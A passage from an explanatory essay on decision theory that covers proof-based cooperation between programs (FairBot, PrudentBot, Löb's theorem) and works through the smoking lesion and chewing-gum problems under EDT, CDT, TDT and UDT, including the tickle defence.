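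This doesn't directly help an agent that searches for proofs in PA. Positive introspection corresponds there to the law that if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in PA. A designer can't remove this property of PA by choosing a different logic of belief. An agent built on Ahrenbach's logics would have to act on something other than proofs in PA, and the paper doesn't provide a decision rule for it. Ahrenbach even leaves open whether such agents would cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

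## Correlation between programs that are not copies

Andy and his copy run the same program, as do the two players in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Almost nobody meets an exact copy of themselves outside thought experiments, so how much TDT and UDT matter in practice depends on how weak the link between two decisions can become before an agent should ignore it.

### From shared code to mere likeness

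The closest link between two programs is shared code. If two machines run the same program on the same input, they give the same output, and an agent can discover the link by comparing their source code symbol by symbol.

Two programs with different code can also provably give the same output. One might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while the other uses Gauss's shortcut. As explained earlier, an agent that searches for proofs can find this link without a diagram. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the other program may be written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. However, no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output.

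Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a weaker correlation, in which two programs agree on only some inputs or on only part of the output. For example, the first bit of your output might encode whether you take one box or both, and the second might encode which hand you use. If the predictor computes only the first bit, the prediction depends on how many boxes you take but not on which hand you use.

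Weakest of all is statistical likeness, where nobody can prove that the two programs agree on anything. To see how much likeness an agent needs, let *a* be the probability that her opponent cooperates if she does, and *b* the probability that the opponent cooperates if she defects. With the payoffs used earlier, her options are worth

Cooperate: 2 × *a*

Defect: 3 × *b* + 1 × (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2 × *b*

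So she should cooperate if *a* − *b* is greater than 1/2. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Here *a* − *b* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she should cooperate.

A high rate of agreement does not by itself make cooperating the better choice. Suppose that 90% of people defect and that everyone decides independently. Two strangers then make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but only because defecting is common. Both *a* and *b* are 0.1, so cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting is worth 1.2.

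The 80% opponent is easy to analyze because its code refers to the agent. In a diagram, one arrow points to its choice from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. Soares and Fallenstein don't know how to draw the diagram when a program resembles the agent without referring to it, or relies on a rough model of how the agent thinks. The lack of rules, which Schwarz complains about, matters most in these cases.

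### Programs that read each other's code

The logic is clearer in a prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program for this game that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

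Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But if one player adds a comment to the code or translates it into another language, both programs defect. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

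Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with a program called FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This isn't obvious, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. The proof that they cooperate doesn't require them to have the same code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

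1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves "if □B, then A" and "if □A, then B".
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves "if □(A and B), then □A and □B".
3. Combining these, PA proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

This is the same theorem that led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. In both cases, finding a proof leads a program to act in a way that makes the proof's conclusion true, but here the conclusion is that both programs cooperate, not one that favors the worse action.

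Löb's theorem doesn't favor cooperation in itself, because the result depends on which proof FairBot searches for. Suppose two programs each defect if PA proves that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. Then both defect, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

The two FairBots can use different axioms. They still cooperate if both of their systems prove everything that some common system proves, and that common system is strong enough for the argument above. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

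### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

An opponent exploits a program by defecting while the program cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Since PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate in that case, so no opponent can exploit FairBot.

This argument works only if the proof system is sound. Suppose a FairBot whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent" meets a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The FairBot's system proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that the opponent will cooperate, so the FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects.

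Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as only decent behavior, using the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might cause a serious outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she can be described as playing a prisoner's dilemma against the virus, which cooperates by leaving her only mildly ill. To cooperate in return, she would have to go out and infect her friends. Nobody thinks she owes the virus this, because its behavior doesn't depend on any prediction of what she will do.

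### PrudentBot

To take advantage of CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot. It cooperates if its opponent passes two tests, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone. FairBot passes it, but PA alone can't prove this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove this fact about itself. PA+1 can, because it includes the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot must defect.

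PA can prove that this proof in PA+1 exists. It therefore proves that FairBot passes the second test, and hence that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. The five steps above then apply again, and both cooperate. Two PrudentBots also cooperate, by a similar argument.

The table gives the choice of the program on the left and, in brackets, the payoff it receives:

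| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates (2) | Cooperates (0) | Cooperates (2) | Cooperates (0) |
| DefectBot | Defects (3) | Defects (1) | Defects (1) | Defects (1) |
| FairBot | Cooperates (2) | Defects (1) | Cooperates (2) | Cooperates (2) |
| PrudentBot | Defects (3) | Defects (1) | Cooperates (2) | Cooperates (2) |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against each of these four opponents. A program of this kind needs the test involving DefectBot, or some other test of how its opponent treats a third program, to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a program's action depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's behavior towards that program. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it. PA proves the same of CooperateBot,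 so the program must treat the two alike and cooperate with both.

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, which base their choices only on what various formal systems prove about their opponents' behavior. A modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike, even if their code looks different. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded version of itself.

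PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they haven't found a satisfactory definition of optimal play that excludes them.

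### Programs with limited time

FairBot as described may search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. Two of these programs cooperate with each other for every sufficiently large *k*, but defect if *k* is too small for any relevant proof. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to guess the outcome, and that all of them either answered incorrectly or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

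Critch's proof uses the version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let *p*(*k*) be the sentence "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". The system proves from the code that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The theorem then implies that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold.

The theorem works for limited searches because the proofs it needs grow much more slowly than the limit. You can prove a general statement for a particular *k* by writing the general proof once and then substituting *k*, which adds only about as many symbols as *k* has binary digits. If *k* is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, for example, it has 333 binary digits.

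Critch also extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. A program is fair in this sense if it always cooperates when its search finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The search must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code, because reasoning about longer code takes more symbols. Any two fair programs cooperate if both their limits are large enough.

Critch thinks this result challenges CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. What the second prints can't affect what the first prints, so a causal theorist may say that the second would have done better by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, so this better outcome was never available.

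A causal theorist can accept the theorem. She would also submit a FairBot, just as she would make an advance commitment in Newcomb's problem, because her submission causally affects what the other program reads. She disagrees with Critch only about what it would be rational to print once the other program has finished reading.

### When the agent can predict its predictor

Reading the other program's code can also hurt an agent. Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast. The agent learns the forecast, treats it as a fact, and takes both boxes because that adds $1,000 either way. The predictor knows the agent can do this, so it foresees the choice and leaves the opaque box empty.

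Slepnev's 2011 post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of the problem. In each version, either the agent or the predictor searches every proof in PA, while the other searches only proofs up to some large length *N*, but in ZFC, which is strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

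Suppose the agent's proof search in PA is unlimited. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its result and therefore whether the opaque box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it is empty, the best payoff PA can prove is $1,000 for taking both, and the agent again takes both. The predictor can prove all of this in ZFC, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

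In the reverse case, the agent has the limited search in ZFC and the predictor has the unlimited search in PA. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that if PA proves the agent takes one box, the agent does. ZFC also proves the converse, since the agent's run is finite and PA can check it step by step. The agent therefore proves that if it takes one box, the predictor will find a proof of this and fill the box. It can't prove that any action yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

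In the second version the agent can't follow the predictor's search to the end, so it never learns the forecast as a separate fact. It knows only that the forecast will match its choice. The agent in the first version lost $999,000 because it could do more computation.

The first agent is arguably right to take both boxes. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so from the agent's point of view the predictor might be unreliable. A commenter on the post still found the result worrying, because PA proves that taking one box yields nothing and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. This one-sided picture of the agent's options resembles the problem of spurious proofs.

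The first agent loses by acting on something it has calculated, as the agent does in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.

### Unequal players

A more capable agent can also lose to a less capable person. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works, but has heard that UDT agents predict people very well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

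The agent treats the 9 as fixed, although the human wrote it only because she expected the agent to give way. If the agent's algorithm always insisted on 5, she might have written 5 too. Her number therefore depends on the agent's algorithm through her vague belief about it, and a search for proofs may not detect this dependence. Insisting on 5 is also risky, since a human who doesn't expect it will still write 9, and both will get nothing.

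Slepnev's own model has difficulties even when the players are equally capable. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the prisoner's dilemma trivial for agents with identical algorithms and payoffs. The case with different algorithms seemed moderately difficult, and for different payoffs Slepnev had "no foothold at all".

The reason is that an agent of this type must prove what each of its actions yields, which in a game depends on what the other player does. The system can immediately prove that the players' actions match if they run the same program, but not if they have different payoffs, because their programs then differ. The system can't predict the other player directly either, because that player also follows the chicken rule. Without a proof for each action, the agent gives up.

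FairBot cooperates even when the payoffs are unequal, because its code doesn't use them. But its designers had already chosen mutual cooperation as the outcome to look for. Slepnev acknowledged that Löbian cooperation works only because it favors one outcome from the start. An agent that starts with only its own payoffs would have to work out which outcome to aim for, and the other agent might prefer a different one. Barasz and colleagues say that programs like FairBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining, without showing how to solve them. They find it even harder to imagine how three programs would divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

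### Are people similar enough?

Hofstadter's argument for cooperation requires players who reason alike. Howard presented a similar argument in 1988 and compared such players to two good students who get the same answer to a sum.

The comparison assumes that both players reason in the same way, but real people disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. If you follow TDT and your opponent is a committed causal theorist, she will defect whatever you conclude. Suppose that a share *s* of your possible opponents reason as you do and so make the same choice, while the rest cooperate at a fixed rate whatever you do. Then *a* − *b* equals *s*, so with the payoffs above you should cooperate only if more than half of your possible opponents reason as you do. Few people have heard of TDT, and those who cooperate usually have other reasons, such as kindness or habit.

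Barasz and colleagues don't claim that their theorems apply to people. They say our ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to exchanging source code. Governments and corporations may be more like the programs in the theorems, but Barasz and colleagues wouldn't consider that application straightforward either. They say the theorems show only that a better decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

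A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* noticed that doubts about people also affect the programs they design. Suppose two people each build an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma. The AIs can't see each other's code, and each designer receives her own AI's payoff. If it is rational for the designers to defect against each other, it also seems rational for them to build AIs that defect, even if that requires adding an exception to a timeless or updateless algorithm. The commenter disliked such exceptions and suggested having the AI do whatever its creator would want, but wasn't sure how that rule relates to UDT.

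The case against treating strangers as near-copies is strong, but even a weak correlation can matter when there is much more to gain than to lose, as in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000 and would owe the driver $10,000 for a rescue. The driver has a 55% chance of rescuing her if she is someone who would pay and a 45% chance if she isn't. Being someone who would pay then raises her chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100,000 to her, and costs her $5,500 on average. The driver only has to be slightly better than chance at telling who will pay, and doesn't have to reason as she does.

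## The smoking lesion worked through under each rule

Parfit's hitchhiker should pay even if her disposition to pay changes the driver's decision only slightly. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is strong evidence of cancer, but TDT and UDT give this correlation no weight. Yudkowsky's chewing-gum version includes enough numbers to work through the calculation under each rule.

### The death rates

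Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine two medical studies. The first finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. The researchers suspect that saliva from chewing wears down the throat's defences. A later study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. It gives these death rates:

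| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

In both rows, people who chew die less often. A test-tube experiment suggests that this is because saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. Chewers die more often as a group only because so many of them have the gene. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

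The gum case is a stronger objection to EDT than the original smoking lesion, because refusing gum raises the agent's risk of death, while refusing a harmless cigarette only means missing a pleasure.

The death rates from the first study are inconsistent with this table. The rate among all chewers is a weighted average of 89% and 8%, so it can't be as high as 90%. The rate among everyone else lies between 11% and 99%, so it can't be as low as 10%. The slip doesn't harm Yudkowsky's argument, but a full calculation requires consistent figures and the frequency of the gene. For illustration, suppose that half of all people chew gum, and that 90% of chewers and 10% of other people have the gene. Then half the population has the gene, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

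Suppose also that the agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, and that she cares only about not dying of an abscess. She should prefer whichever act has the lower death rate, but the rules differ in how they calculate that rate.

### Conditioning and intervening

EDT and CDT both average the two rows of the table. They differ only in how much weight they give each row:

EDT: P(death | act) = Σ P(gene status | act) × P(death | gene status, act)

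CDT: P(death | do(act)) = Σ P(gene status) × P(death | gene status, act)

Here the sum covers having the gene and lacking it. An EDT agent first asks what her act would tell her about her genes. If she chews, she is 90% likely to have the gene, and if she doesn't, she is 10% likely to have it:

Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Don't chew: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

She therefore avoids gum. (This is plain EDT, without the "tickle defence", according to which her urge to chew has already told her about the gene.)

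A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the gene to her act. Her probability of having the gene stays at 50% whatever she does:

Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

She chews. She would do so however common the gene was, because chewing has the lower rate in both rows.

The EDT agent would avoid gum even if the correlation were weaker than in this example. If half the population chews gum and half has the gene, she avoids gum once about 54% of chewers have the gene, compared with 46% of non-chewers.

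Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derives a general condition from a similar case. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes some people ill, and researchers have speculated that it also makes people fond of cats. Let *s* be the small pleasure of adoring cats and *B* the large harm of the illness. An EDT agent adores cats only if

*s* / *B* > P(ill | adores cats) − P(ill | doesn't)

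In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, a ratio of 0.001. An EDT agent therefore gives up smoking if the cancer rate among smokers is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than among other people. Altair, whose version replaces smoking with adoring cats and the lesion with a parasite, objects that the choice shouldn't depend on such a difference, because adoring cats can't give anyone the parasite. A CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to get cancer whether or not she smokes, so she smokes however small the pleasure is.

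The same comparison produced the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem, since at that accuracy the agent's choice changes the probability of a full box by exactly 0.001. The EDT and CDT agents each do the same calculation in both problems, and neither formula uses information that would distinguish a gene from a predictor.

### Louie's diagram

Nobody predicts or simulates the agent in the gum problem as described so far, so if she follows TDT, the only arrow from her computation leads to her act. Setting the computation's output then has the same effect as setting the act, so TDT gives the same figures as CDT, 48.5% and 55%. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about FDT. Their agent imagines smoking with some probability *p* of cancer, then refraining with the same *p*, and decides to smoke.

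Yudkowsky also works through a case in which other people run the same computation as the agent. He starts by asking how the correlation between chewing gum and the gene could last. If everyone were a causal decision theorist, they would all chew gum after reading the second study, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines that most people instinctively follow plain EDT and avoid gum, while the gene turns its carriers, including one called Louie, into a different sort of decision theorist who chews it.

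The diagram for Louie's world has five nodes:

- **E** is the output of the evidential computation, which is "avoid gum".
- **X** is the output of the computation that carriers run, which is "chew gum".
- **The gene** is either present or absent.
- **The act** depends on X if the person has the gene and on E if she doesn't.
- **The abscess** depends on the gene and the act.

The gene determines which of the two computations a person runs. It has no arrow into E or X, because each is the fixed result of a fixed computation. Similarly, a factory setting might determine whether a calculator adds or multiplies, but it can't change the product of 678 and 987. E and X have no arrows into the gene either.

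In this world, all chewers have the gene and nobody else does. Chewers therefore die at a rate of 89% and other people at a rate of 11%, which is as close as the table can come to the rates in the first study. An EDT agent compares those two numbers and avoids gum. Louie, if he follows TDT, compares the two possible outputs of X:

| Output of X | What carriers do | Death rate among carriers | People who have the gene |
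|---|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | All chew | 89% | The same |
| Avoid gum | All avoid gum | 99% | The same |

He chews, even if he isn't sure which computation he runs. Changing E's output from "avoid" to "chew" would lower the death rate among people without the gene from 11% to 8%.

The 11% that attracts the EDT agent is the death rate of people who run a different computation, so it isn't among Louie's options. To count it as the result of avoiding gum, Louie would have to imagine that he avoids gum while every other carrier chews, even though they all run the same computation. If X output "avoid gum", nobody in the population would chew, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

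According to Yudkowsky, a CDT agent makes this sort of mistake in Newcomb's problem by imagining that Andy and his copy choose differently. An EDT agent gets that problem right because she expects the two choices to match. In the gum problem, the EDT agent makes the mistake by separating one carrier from the rest. The CDT agent ignores the other carriers but still chooses correctly, because what they do has no effect on her health.

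In Andy's diagram, one arrow from his computation leads to his copy's choice and from there to the million dollars. In Louie's diagram, the arrows from X lead to the acts of many people, but none leads to a gene. So a problem isn't like Newcomb's just because other people run the same computation as the agent. Something the agent cares about must also depend on what those people do.

Yudkowsky suggests an experiment in which abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and everyone faces a fresh risk of one each day. If somebody persuades an EDT agent without the gene to chew gum for a few months, she will get abscesses at the low rate of chewers without the gene, although EDT had led her to expect the high rate of chewers in general. She can reply that her prediction was about people who choose to chew, and that they do get abscesses at the high rate. She can also reply that someone who chews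 for an experiment has a different motive from ordinary chewers, so she had no reason to expect their rate for herself. The first reply seems weak, since she wants to know about her own throat. The second is better, but it also gives her a reason to chew, which changes EDT's verdict.

### The lesion as a world program

For UDT, the problem has to take the form of a program that calls the agent's algorithm S. A short version is:

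```
def world(gene):
    if S("gum") is "chew":
        risk = 89% if gene else 8%
    else:
        risk = 99% if gene else 11%
    return risk
```

The gene is an input to the program, as the coin was in counterfactual mugging, so its value is settled without any call to S. Let *g* be the prior weight the agent gives to the world in which the gene is present. Her two outputs compare as follows:

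Chew: 0.89 × *g* + 0.08 × (1 − *g*)

Don't chew: 0.99 × *g* + 0.11 × (1 − *g*)

Chewing lowers the average risk by 0.03 + 0.07 × *g*, which is positive for every *g*. When *g* is one half, the risk is again 48.5% with chewing and 55% without.

In Louie's world, the program calls S only if the gene is present, and otherwise calls the evidential computation, which returns "avoid gum". With *g* at one half, the average risk is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50% if S returns "chew" and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% if it doesn't. A call to S implies that Louie has the gene, but he doesn't need to update on that, for the same reason as in Dai's urn example. The world without the gene adds 5.5 percentage points to both sums, so it can't affect which is lower.

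The gene might instead work by giving people a craving for gum. Suppose everyone with the gene has the craving and nobody else does. The craving is then part of what S receives as input, and the agent can choose a policy for both inputs:

| With the craving | Without the craving | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chew | Chew | 48.5% |
| Chew | Don't chew | 50% |
| Don't chew | Chew | 53.5% |
| Don't chew | Don't chew | 55% |

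The best policy is to always chew. The gene affects which input S receives but not what S returns for a given input, and no policy changes who has the gene.

Slepnev's proof-searching agent also chews, provided that the gene's presence is computed without calling the agent. Suppose the agent's utility is its chance of survival. If the gene is present, PA proves that chewing yields 11% and not chewing yields 1%. If it is absent, PA proves that chewing yields 92% and not chewing yields 89%. The chicken rule excludes misleading proofs, so the agent chews in either case. The troll bridge problem differs because the hidden fault there is an inconsistency in the logic that the agent searches, so a proof connects crossing to the fault, whereas no such proof connects chewing to the gene.

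Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem calls the agent for both the prediction and the choice, while the gum program calls it only for the choice. If we replace the call for the prediction with a coin toss, the box is full half the time whatever the agent does, so UDT recommends taking both boxes.

### Turning each problem into the other

*Did EDT get it right all along?*, a LessWrong post, calls cases like the smoking lesion "medical Newcomb problems". It notes that EDT and TDT both take one box in Newcomb's original problem but disagree about the medical ones. However, a small change to the gum case shows that TDT's answer doesn't depend on whether a problem is about medicine.

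Suppose a scientist predicts, before each child is born, whether it will grow up to chew gum. The scientist gives the gene to 90% of predicted chewers and to 10% of everyone else, and the predictions are always right. If half of all people chew, the statistics are exactly what they were before. But the world program now has to include something like this:

```
if predict(S, "gum") is "chew":
    gene is present with probability 90%
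else:
    gene is present with probability 10%
```

The agent's output now affects the gene, because the program calculates it before assigning the gene. For TDT and UDT, the risk is 80.9% with chewing and 19.8% without, the same figures that EDT gave for the original problem, so both theories now recommend avoiding gum. EDT still recommends avoiding it and CDT still recommends chewing, because the change affects neither rule.

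The reverse change turns Newcomb's problem into something like the lesion. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that someone could stage Newcomb's problem with present-day technology, because the predictor only needs to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. It could rely on statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age, school grades and place of birth. If the predictor fills the box based only on where people were born, the world program determines what is in the box without calling S. TDT and UDT then recommend taking both boxes, however often people from some towns take only one.

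Neal, who defends CDT, also recommends both boxes in these realistic cases. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, CDT recommends one box, because the participant may herself be the simulation, as in counterfactual mugging. So a causal theorist can switch to one box at nearly the same point as a TDT agent. But only the TDT agent would take one box if the predictor used a reliable shortcut instead of a simulation.

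Many possible predictors fall between these extremes. School grades are evidence of where a person grew up, but they may also reflect how she reasons. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) offers a way to measure the difference using structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its direct causes. One variable is the decision theory a person follows. In the smoking lesion problem, this variable influences her health only through her decision whether to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, it also appears in the equation for the prediction, because the predictor might observe things that her decision theory affects, such as her eye movements or brain activity.

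Sjölander compares theories by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker made everyone follow a given one. In the lesion problem, CDT does at least as well as EDT by this standard, provided that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses. This remains true if the lesion influences which decision theory people follow, as the gene does in Louie's world. In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the amount by which making people follow CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Followers of CDT then do better only if

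Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about followers of either theory, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and followers of EDT do far better. Δ is zero if the predictor looks only at birthplaces.

The 0.001 is the same ratio as in Altair's condition. Altair compares it with how much more often people who perform the act suffer the harm, whereas Sjölander compares it with how much the prediction would change if people followed a different theory. In the original gum problem, chewers are 80 percentage points more likely than other people to have the gene, but changing how people decide wouldn't change anyone's genes. A TDT or UDT agent therefore needs to know how a correlation arises as well as how strong it is. If she knows only that a predictor was right 60% of the time, she can't tell whether the predictor studied people's reasoning or their birthplaces.

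## Does the smoking lesion really separate the rules?

The calculations for the gum case assume that an EDT agent knows nothing about herself that bears on whether she has the gene. Many defenders of EDT reject this assumption. If they are right, EDT also recommends smoking in the lesion problem, and the problem gives no reason to prefer TDT or UDT.

To test this, suppose half of all people have the lesion, everyone with it gets the cancer, and nobody else does. The lesion is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and the cancer costs her $1,000,000.

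### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells asked how a lesion could make anyone smoke. The natural answer is that it gives people a desire for cigarettes. An agent who notices this desire, or "tickle", gets the bad news before she decides anything. Suppose 90% of people who feel the tickle have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. An EDT agent conditions on everything she knows, including the tickle, so her options are worth

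Smoke: 1,000 − 0.9 × 1,000,000 = −899,000

Refrain: −0.9 × 1,000,000 = −900,000

According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent would. The defence works if the lesion affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and if she knows what those are.

Neal finds the tickle defence a little too clever. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, but Neal suspects that they think so because smoking doesn't cause the cancer, and that the tickle was added afterwards to keep causes out of the reasoning. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, says that an agent who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, meaning one that could show which rule is correct. Ahmed seems right wherever people's intuitions come from, because a case in which EDT and CDT agree can't count against either.

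### Agents who can't feel the urge

Eells extended the defence to agents who feel no tickle. Such an agent can still learn about her desires by deliberating:

1. She compares her options by plain EDT and reaches a tentative conclusion.
2. The conclusion depends on her beliefs and desires, so it tells her something about them, and therefore about the lesion.
3. The lesion can affect her choice only through those beliefs and desires. Once she has taken them into account, her final act carries no further news.
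4. She compares her options again. Smoking is now better by $1,000.

Philosophers call this a "metatickle", because the sign is a fact about her deliberation instead of a feeling.

This argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor based the forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, then for an agent who knows them, her choice provides no further evidence about the forecast. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, and Eells held that a rational agent takes both. An evidential theorist who defends smoking in this way therefore gives up the million dollars that made EDT attractive.

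Neal objects that the argument requires every player to be perfectly rational, in which case they would all make the same choice and predicting it would be trivial. Real players hold mistaken views about decision theory for decades, so a player's choice can still be evidence about the forecast even if she knows her own beliefs and desires.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises a different objection. Even if deliberation does remove the misleading evidence, it need not lead to the right act. When one act is better whatever the hidden facts are, as smoking is here, it comes out best under any probabilities. In other cases, which act comes out best depends on the agent's probabilities when she stops deliberating. The paper's example is the "Popcorn Problem", in which someone badly wants popcorn and neither act is better in every circumstance.

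An evidential theorist who endorses both smoking in the lesion problem and taking one box in Newcomb's problem must explain why self-knowledge cancels the evidence only in the first. Ahmed gives a reason why it doesn't cancel the evidence in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players may share a way of deliberating as well as their desires, and a player can't know where her deliberation will lead until she has finished it. So even if she knows her inclinations, her choice is still evidence about the other player's. The same argument applies to a predictor who studies how people deliberate, but not to a lesion that only makes them want cigarettes.

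### A correlation that dies out

Yudkowsky argues that the correlation would disappear if everyone who knew the statistics chewed gum. The same argument applies to smoking, but it matters which people the agent compares herself with.

Suppose 90% of the population learn the facts about the lesion and smoke, while the rest behave as before. About 52% of smokers now have the lesion. Only 10% of non-smokers do, because the people who still refrain are all uninformed. The gap is 42 percentage points, and a gap of 0.1 points is enough to outweigh the pleasure of smoking, so an EDT agent who used these figures would refrain.

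But the agent knows that she is informed, so she should compare herself with informed people. They all smoke, except for a few who refrain by accident. If these accidents are unrelated to the lesion, half of those who smoke and half of those who refrain have it. Her choice is then no evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking.

Informed EDT agents could not all go on refraining either. If they did, they would smoke only by accident, so smoking would again be no evidence of the lesion, and they would all prefer to smoke. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post by Demski, calls the original problem ill-posed because people with the lesion are supposed to smoke more often than others, which can't be true if everyone is an EDT agent who refrains.

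Sjölander makes a similar point with a causal model. The choice of an agent who follows EDT or CDT depends only on her rule and her beliefs. If the lesion affects neither, it can cause smoking only in people who follow another rule. Their behaviour creates the correlation between the lesion and smoking, and an EDT agent who knows that she isn't one of them has no obvious reason to apply that correlation to herself.

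So the problem separates EDT from CDT only if the lesion influences informed agents in a way they can't detect. Yudkowsky's story about Louie, in which the gene determines which decision computation a person runs, is one attempt to construct such a case.

### A lesion that acts on the decision rule

Eells and Ahmed both considered a lesion that changes how people decide, and both dismissed it. Eells argued that rational people all use the correct rule, so no lesion can affect which rule a rational person uses. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion must also cause smoking in people who have never heard of the correlation. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, so the lesion can't influence them by changing which of the two they follow.

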